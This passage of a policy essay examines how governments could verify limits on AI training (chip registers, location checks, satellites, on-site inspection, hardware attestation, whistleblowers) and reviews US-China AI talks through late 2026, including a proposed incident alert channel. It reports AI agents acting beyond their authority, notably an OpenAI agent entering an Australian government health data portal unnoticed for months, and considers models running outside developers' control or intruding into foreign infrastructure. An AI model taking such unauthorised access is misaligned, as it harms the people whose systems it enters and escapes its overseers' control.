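Besides looking for hidden sites, Baker and colleagues would have inspectors check that developers did the work they declared, that this work met the rules, and that the declared data centres were used for nothing else. A government that wanted to cheat would do so wherever inspection was weakest.

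### Registers of chips

A register would list every AI chip, its owner and its location. No international register exists, but investigators can already trace most chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group, linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A hidden site with 10,000 chips would hold 0.05% of the world's total, so a register could be 99.9% complete and still miss it. New chips are easier to track because inspectors can number each one at the factory.

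Owners also move chips, so a register soon goes out of date. One remedy is to have each chip answer a signal from a server in a known place. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 km of the server. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a study by the think tank IAPS, rates this method as relatively cheap but notes that it reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse.

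The US Congress is considering a Chip Security Act that would require exporters to use a check of this kind. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

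The bill also allows periodic audits as an alternative to location signals. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, so a buyer might have time to prepare. Rehman has no legal training, but the criticism fits the text she quotes.

### Satellites and electricity records

A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. In one analysis cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, software examining satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. This was a single study using public images, and intelligence agencies can probably do better, but the cooling equipment on a site a tenth as large looks much like a hospital's or a supermarket's.

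Electricity records can help identify data centres because they draw power day and night, but so do smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines. A government could also hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten think concealing 100,000 chips would be difficult, but they cannot completely rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Governments can already use satellites to monitor data centers without the other side's permission. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends them as an independent check on permits and company statements, which can be incomplete. Satellites cannot show what the chips inside a building are computing.

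### Inspectors on site

Inspectors could start visiting data centres as soon as governments let them in. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes inspectors counting chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and colleagues would have inspectors check declared sites continuously. If inspectors could not tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off, since confirming that a chip is off is much easier than working out what it is calculating.

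But counting equipment is not foolproof. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert servers to China. MCAC's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a copy of the Justice Department's announcement, says they allegedly set up dummy servers to mislead inspectors. Inspectors checking an AI agreement would therefore need to test some of the machines they count.

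*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes the most ambitious version of on-site inspection, in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could question staff and read internal messages, code and records of chip use, and could use AI to search all this for violations. Choussat and Khoja argue that none of this requires new technology, and compare it to the inspections in which Americans and Russians counted each other's warheads.

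That comparison understates how much the companies would lose, because inspectors learn little about how to build a warhead by counting warheads, whereas they can learn exactly how to train a better model by reading a research log. Choussat and Khoja reply that trade secrets leak anyway, since staff change jobs and spies can break in. But a leading company would still lose more than its rivals by opening its records, and could lobby its government to refuse.

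### Checks built into chips

Security features in chips could reduce how much inspectors need to see. With secure boot, a chip starts only if it is running approved software. Confidential computing lets an approved program work on encrypted data without showing the data to either party, so an inspector could test a model without copying it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that chips could report how much compute a run used, or which data and training methods it used, while keeping the model secret.

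Versions of both features are already on sale, and the UK AI Security Institute has used some of them in a trial of confidential safety tests with Anthropic. But companies designed them for ordinary cybersecurity, and Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break the current versions. They think owners might have to replace insecure chips.

Each government would also have to trust that nobody had tampered with the chips during design or production. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026) found that no single technique gives enough protection against this. China would have obvious reasons to suspect an American chip that reports on its owner, and the United States might doubt reports from a Chinese one.

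### Records of training runs

Devices outside the chips could avoid some of this distrust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes fitting a network tap to every data cable that enters or leaves a data centre. The taps would compute a hash of the traffic, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but does not reveal its contents. A company could therefore keep its data private but could not change it later without being detected.

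Inspectors would choose pieces of the declared work at random, have the company supply the original data to a secure facility, and repeat the calculation. If the results differed, the declaration would be false. If 1% of the pieces were false, repeating 300 of them would catch at least one about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), so inspectors would need to repeat only a tiny part of a large run.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes running these repeat calculations on two sets of computers, one trusted by each side, and comparing the results. The two governments would not have to agree on a chip that both trusted, but they would still need to know where all the large data centres were. A related draft, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, leaves out that question as more political than technical.

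These systems are still at the research stage. The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The startup Lucid Computing is letting a government-funded team attack its system on racks of H100s and publish the failures. A rack holds at most a few dozen of these chips, so a successful pilot would not by itself show that a system works at a site with 100,000. In July 2025 *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report, judged that governments could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

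### Whistleblowers

Governments could set up whistleblower programmes with little technical preparation. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) notes that such programmes have exposed misconduct in other sensitive industries. The chance of exposing a violation depends heavily on how many people know about it. If each person had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would do so is about 87% with 200 people and 18% with 20.

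Those numbers are too favorable to the inspectors, since staff on a secret state project would be chosen for loyalty and could face prison for talking. Interviews have the same weakness. Baker and colleagues count national intelligence agencies as a separate source of evidence. These agencies can work without the other side's consent but may be unwilling to show an international body how they learned something.

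### How chips compare with plutonium

Some critics argue that AI has no equivalent of plutonium. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that the nuclear system is essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something outsiders cannot get elsewhere. It says chips do not meet this condition because smugglers can move them, Chinese companies may learn to make equally good ones, and better methods reduce the number a developer needs.

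Brundage expects chips to be easier to track than nuclear technology because there is one TSMC and one ASML but nine nuclear powers. Comparing companies with countries is not quite fair, but Belfield's count of suppliers supports the same conclusion. Having so few suppliers helps most with counting new chips in the next few years. If China built its own supply chain, an export cartel would lose much of its power, but a treaty that included China could send inspectors to Chinese factories too.

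| | Nuclear material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Countability | Inspectors measure it with some error, and 8 kg of plutonium matters | Inspectors can count single chips exactly, but companies sold millions before any register existed |
| Detectability | It gives off radiation and leaves traces after removal | Large sites need visible cooling and a lot of power, but a chip leaves no telltale trace |
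| Speed of breakout | The 2015 deal aimed to keep Iran about a year from having enough for a bomb | A large run may take months, but chips already in use can start one at once |
| Other uses | Mainly electricity, plus medicine and research | Almost any business, science or military work |

The most awkward difference for inspectors may be how quickly a state could switch from permitted to banned work. Ordinary reactor fuel needs much more enrichment before it can be used in a bomb, whereas a data centre used to answer customers' questions in the morning might be able to begin a banned training run in the afternoon. Inspectors would therefore need to monitor large sites all the time rather than visit occasionally.

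AI Frontiers also argues that a first atomic bomb changes a country's position immediately, while better AI adds to its power gradually. If so, no amount of compute is as clearly significant as 8 kg of plutonium, and any limit on compute will be somewhat arbitrary, but a small violation would also matter less. The article acknowledges that superintelligence might be an exception, and superintelligence is what most treaty proposals are meant to prevent.

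### Smuggled chips

The record of American export controls suggests that governments track chips poorly. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. The estimate is based on indictments and press reports, and its range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling goes undetected. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites another estimate of over 450,000 chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025.

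A single project with 660,000 H100s could complete the 100-day run from the earlier example in about 15 days. These chips are actually divided among many buyers, but a register based on official sales would list all of them in the wrong country.

This is limited evidence about how a treaty would work, because China never agreed to the American controls and selling the restricted chips is not illegal there. Under a treaty, China would have promised to declare these chips. It might still hold some back, and the chips' owners could be afraid to admit how they got them. An amnesty for chips declared in the first few months would reduce that fear.

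### Cheaper training and progress without it

Even a perfect count of chips would become less useful as training methods improved. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, a hidden site that would need 1,000 days to train a model today would need 333 days if it started a year from now, and 111 if it started in two years. A government that waited a year before starting would finish about 700 days from now, sooner than one that began immediately.

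Governments would therefore have to keep lowering the ceiling and looking for smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that tracking new chips and monitoring known ones would keep working after the search for hidden sites had failed. Baker and colleagues think no agreement could keep a given level of AI out of reach forever. An agreement could still give governments time to prepare defences before that level became widely available.

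Spreading a training run across ordinary computers is a more distant worry. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the largest successful decentralised run has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale. It also cites an estimate that training one frontier model this way would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, which no government could use secretly.

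A ceiling on training also does not limit progress that needs no large training run. Developers can improve an existing model with further training on particular tasks, give it more time to work on each problem, or have thousands of copies do AI research. Automated research could matter most, since it might speed up everything else. Choussat and Khoja would let inspectors limit how much compute companies use for it and how long AI agents may work unsupervised.

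Such limits require inspectors to judge what a piece of work is for, which is much harder than counting operations. Inspectors could also test the resulting models, but MIRI says AI abilities are still growing faster than evaluators' capacity to test them. The methods Baker and colleagues describe are meant for work that occupies thousands of chips for months, and most might not catch a smaller project.

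### Military secrecy

Armed forces would resist inspection more than companies would. The Oxford report finds that detailed rules on AI in weapons and other mobile military devices face severe political obstacles. A drone may carry only one small chip, and an inspector who examined its software closely enough to check compliance might also learn how to defeat the drone.

A treaty could leave out weapons and cover only large data centres, but it could not safely exempt military data centres, since a government could use an exempt site for a banned run. Governments might accept having to declare such sites. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, even though this could have helped an attacker choose targets. Checking what a military data centre was computing would be more intrusive, and engineers have yet to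 prove the technology that might allow it without exposing secrets.

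## Talks between governments on AI, 2023 to 2026

Inspectors need an agreement to check, and the leading AI powers have not yet agreed on any limit to how capable a model may be. Since 2023 their officials have met at global summits, at the UN and in separate talks between the United States and China. At most of these meetings, governments learned about a danger or were reassured about a rival. They have barely discussed the harder tasks of limiting what states do, inspecting them and punishing those that cheat.

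### Four summits

In November 2023, Britain hosted the first of four AI summits, at Bletchley Park. Governments there signed a declaration on AI risks and backed a scientific report on the subject, which the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led.

| Summit | Main result | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU recognised catastrophic risks and backed a scientific report | Informing |
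| Seoul, May 2024 | 16 companies promised to set limits on the risks they would take | Limiting, but voluntary |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused | Mostly symbolic |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Dozens of countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a voluntary declaration on spreading AI's benefits | Some benefit sharing |

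The 2024 Seoul summit came closest to setting a limit. Sixteen companies, including one from China, each promised to state what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model they could not keep below that level. The promise therefore covered developers on both sides of the race. But the companies chose their own thresholds, and nobody outside the companies can penalise them for changing those thresholds.

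The later summits paid less attention to catastrophic risk. In Paris, Vice President JD Vance said that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". In New Delhi, Kratsios said that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States still endorsed the New Delhi declaration, presumably because it committed countries to very little.

### The United Nations and the American refusal

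In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the scientific panel that later examined the OpenAI break-ins, along with the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments scheduled for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel can inform governments, but it cannot demand a company's records or give anyone orders. Even so, the United States opposed it. The assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

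The Trump administration does not object to every kind of international check. In his 2025 speech to the General Assembly, Trump proposed using AI to verify the ban on biological weapons. But the administration rejects an international body with authority over American AI, as Kratsios said the same week. Trump repeated the point on 19 November 2026 at a summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) in Shenzhen. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), he opposed global rules that could stifle the technology, but accepted that it had harmful elements that needed careful management.

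Other governments pushed in the opposite direction during the General Assembly's main week in September 2026. Finland and Norway led a declaration by 22 countries, about a ninth of the UN's members. Secretary-General António Guterres called for responsible pacing of AI, and executives of AI companies briefed the Security Council. Neither Finland nor Norway has a frontier developer to restrain, so their declaration can put pressure on the United States and China but cannot itself slow any training runs.

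The Security Council could do more. In 2004 it ordered every state to adopt laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists. A similar order on dangerous AI models would suit what Barrett calls a weakest-link problem, where safety depends on whichever state does least. Such an order would not help with the race, because the United States and China can each veto any measure aimed at themselves.

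China presents itself as the defender of the UN's role. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry was asked in September whether talks with Washington were enough to govern AI globally. The ministry replied that the UN should be the main channel and that China would keep talking to the United States as well. China has also proposed its own World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang announced the idea in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping promoted it at that year's APEC summit.

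Beijing has practical reasons for these preferences. Each country has one vote in the General Assembly, where China can expect wide support from developing countries. The United States kept the Intelsat negotiations away from the UN in the 1960s partly because of this voting rule. An organisation based in Shanghai could also offer Chinese technology to poorer countries, much as the superpowers once competed to give away research reactors. That would be benefit sharing, but it could become another part of the contest if the United States offered its own technology only to countries that did not join.

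### The first American and Chinese talks

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold official talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. Their delegations met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because the United States sent technical experts, led by officials from the White House and the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials.

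The two governments also wanted different things from the meeting. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China seemed to see the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks had once done. The Americans treated them as a specialised channel for managing national security risks. A delegation sent to improve relations has little reason to bring engineers or details of its models.

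In November 2024 Biden and Xi met again in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the second round of talks, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) judges the overall results of the talks to be modest.

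The Lima statement did set a limit, though neither country could inspect the other's nuclear command system to check compliance. Like the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, the limit was easy to accept because neither government wanted to do what it ruled out. The Geneva talks did not continue after Biden's presidency. An agreement meant to slow AI development for years would have to survive several changes of government.

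Trump and Xi agreed to resume official talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without such talks, given how fast the technology was advancing.

*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports former American officials' argument that talks would also serve US security by giving Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This argument may win support in Washington, but gaining such insight is a less promising way to calm a race, because in the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, two teams that learn they are close together can become more reckless. It would be safer for the two governments to share how they test models than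 how advanced their best models are.

### The agreement of September 2026

On 20 September, four days before Xi visited the White House, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed an alert system for AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks did not cover American controls on chip exports. Reuters, in a report carried by ThePrint, said that Washington was worried about a future Chinese model as capable of cyberattacks as Anthropic's Mythos, and wanted to raise the alleged distillation of American models.

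China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that China and the United States had held an AI dialogue as part of their trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). It was the first under that arrangement, though the two countries had discussed AI before. Moving the talks into the trade consultations could help, because Bessent has far more influence with the president than the officials who went to Geneva had with theirs. But it also makes it easier to trade AI safety against tariffs or coal purchases, and a trade dispute could now interrupt the AI talks.

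At the White House on 24 September, Xi told Trump that the two countries should each develop their own strengths instead of guarding against each other, according to Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026). The remark was probably a complaint about the chip controls. Xi also said that humans must keep control of AI, and Trump replied that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep discussing it.

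The two governments then published separate accounts of what they had agreed, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents them together.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They agree on its establishment |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
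| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

Most of the wording matches, so the two sides had evidently negotiated it. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese text, published a day later, kept "AI". The difference could matter because the executive order that Trump signed a few days afterwards called for a new American definition of super intelligence. If that definition is narrower, the two governments could have different ideas of which incidents to report.

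The dates also differ slightly, so a meeting in October would have satisfied the American text but not the Chinese one. More importantly, both texts provide only for talks and, in an emergency, a warning. Neither limits what anyone may build, allows inspections or sets a penalty.

### What happened in November

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the plan in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two countries to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. He also warned against illusions about their differences. In September, according to the same report, Trump had been reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to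 preserve American leadership.

Exchanging test methods would be more useful than another declaration. If both governments could detect the same dangerous behaviour, they would have a basis for a common rule on when a model is too dangerous to release. Sharing tests would also give away fairly little, because a country can use another's test, such as one for whether a model will help make a pathogen, without learning how to build a better model.

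Chinese expectations were more detailed. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, cites people involved in the talks who said that time had been short in September and that specific issues would wait until November. It suggests that the two sides first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, then settle which incidents to report, how quickly and what information to share. They would also decide what to do about a government that failed to report, which is the only one of the post's suggestions that comes near enforcement. The post also calls for more countries to have a say.

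Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination to prevent AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control, and that Trump called for cooperation on farm goods, energy and super intelligence. The two sides agreed to write an action plan for their overall relationship. The account does not mention a session of the AI dialogue or the incident channel.

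It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and the presidents did discuss AI there, so Washington might count that as the exchange. But in an article for the Chinese news outlet Caixin on 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri still described the next round only as scheduled for that month (*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026)). Neither government is known to have published an agreed definition of an incident or a shared method for testing models. Abiri proposed that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system, since an incident channel is useful only once something has gone wrong.

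In the most substantial claim about November's results, Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This would go well beyond the Lima statement, which reserved only nuclear decisions for humans and otherwise called for military AI to be developed prudently and responsibly. But Bessent referred to both "any military decisions" and "major military actions", which are very different promises, and the Chinese account contains only the general line about human control.

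Human involvement can also be a weak safeguard. CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026) recounts an American report about a naval patrol in which an AI system wrongly identified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material. An officer looked again, found that AI had helped write the intelligence report, and stopped the mistake, but the military had already begun preparing to board the ship. An effective rule would have to specify what the person must check and how much time they must have to do it.

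### The incident channel and the 1963 hotline

Commentators often compare the new channel to the "red telephone" between Moscow and Washington, a hotline that actually carried written messages. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the American government took almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. The two countries agreed on a direct line in June 1963, and it was working by the end of August.

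The hotline proved useful during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When American aircraft flew towards a damaged US Navy ship in the eastern Mediterranean, President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow what they were doing, so that Soviet commanders would not mistake them for an attack on Egypt. The hotline did nothing to limit weapons, and the two countries' combined stockpile of warheads did not peak until about 1986, more than 20 years after they installed the line.

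The AI channel could serve a similar purpose. A malfunctioning American model that broke into a Chinese power company would look much like a cyberattack, and a quick message might prevent retaliation. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. By 17 November, public statements still did not cover who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister, told CCTV News in the autumn that he understood the channel was already running, but Bessent later spoke only of an agreement to set it up.

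A closer precedent is a 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and start a war. An AI version could begin with a short list of events that require a warning, such as a model running outside its developer's control or entering critical infrastructure abroad.

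The largest difference from the Cold War is who learns of an accident first. The American and Soviet governments controlled their own missiles, while companies run most frontier models and may not know what those models have done. CCTV News reports that an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government health data portal in June 2026. OpenAI noticed only in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. A hotline between governments would not have shortened most of that delay.

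An example with invented numbers shows why slow detection matters. Suppose an American AI system damages a network in China, and Beijing considers an accident and a deliberate attack equally likely. Washington sends a warning after 80% of accidents and, as a cover story, after 20% of attacks. A warning then raises the chance that the damage was accidental to 80%, and silence lowers it to 20%. But if developers notice only a quarter of accidents in time, Washington can warn Beijing after only 20% of them. Warnings would then be equally common after accidents and attacks, so Beijing could learn nothing from them. If Beijing didn't know how slow detection was, it could take silence as evidence of an attack and be more suspicious than if there were no warning channel.

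So the channel needs domestic rules that make developers monitor their systems and report incidents to their own governments within hours or days. The other government must also be willing to answer. In February 2023, China refused a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

### Developers ask for a slower race

In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. A government could support this work before deciding whether to use the tools.

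Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September, though he opposes a general pause. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, supported the call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei set out what American law should require of frontier developers, including risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

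Unlike anything in the talks between governments, this plan would subject developers to inspections and limits, and a court could punish those that broke the law. But it would apply only in the United States. If a Chinese developer kept working through a 90-day wait while an American one made no progress, the American developer would fall behind by a factor of about 1.8 on METR's time horizon, assuming that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. For a 60-day wait, the factor would be about 1.5. The real gap would be smaller because the American company could continue other work, but the risk of falling behind is why American politicians will ask what China is doing in the meantime.

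David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies bend regulation to their own advantage, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). There is some basis for the suspicion, because large developers can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than small ones and could influence which models the government classes as frontier. But a ban on risky training and a compulsory wait would mostly restrict the leading companies, so the plan would be a poor way for them to protect their lead. Lawmakers could also reduce the risk of capture by exempting small developers and keeping company staff off the body that sets the thresholds, so Sacks's objection is a better argument for writing the law carefully than for rejecting it.

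### Whether the talks could lead to limits

The hopeful reading is that the United States and China have started with the easiest problem and may go on to harder ones. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two countries need a habit of talking before something goes badly wrong. Analysts cited in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) thought the September summit had produced no major breakthrough, but that its working groups could keep disputes from escalating. The United States and the Soviet Union reached their first treaty limiting nuclear missiles in 1972, nine years after they set up their hotline.

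Some Chinese experts favour the same gradual approach. A Tsinghua scholar quoted in the newsletter AI Safety in China considers a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and recommends narrow subjects where both countries clearly share the risk. Her suggestions include exchanges on safety tests, joint exercises and a common vocabulary. She also warns that each side could mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack, the danger the incident channel is best suited to reduce.

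Sceptics can point out that the competition has intensified during the talks. The American rule restricting China's use of chips in foreign data centres took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the new chip controls, an unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington among the strains on relations. After the summit, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Brookings says the dialogue has to address questions including chip controls, open-source models and Chinese access to American models. The September talks did not cover chips, which are China's main grievance and what most proposals would use to verify a treaty.

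The sceptical reading fits the evidence better so far. Governments can use an incident channel to tell each other about accidents, but a government deciding whether to race needs to know whether its rival is holding back, and even honest reports of every accident would not show that. The channel is still worth having because it can lower the chance that an AI failure starts a war, even while both countries go on building as fast as they can.

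The talks could still affect the race if they moved from accidents to safety testing before release. If both governments ran the same safety tests on their companies' new models and told each other which tests each model had passed, each would have some evidence that the other was taking time over safety. If the race is a stag hunt, that kind of assurance makes it rational to slow down. The governments could begin without inspectors or a treaty, although each would at first have to trust the other's reported results. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
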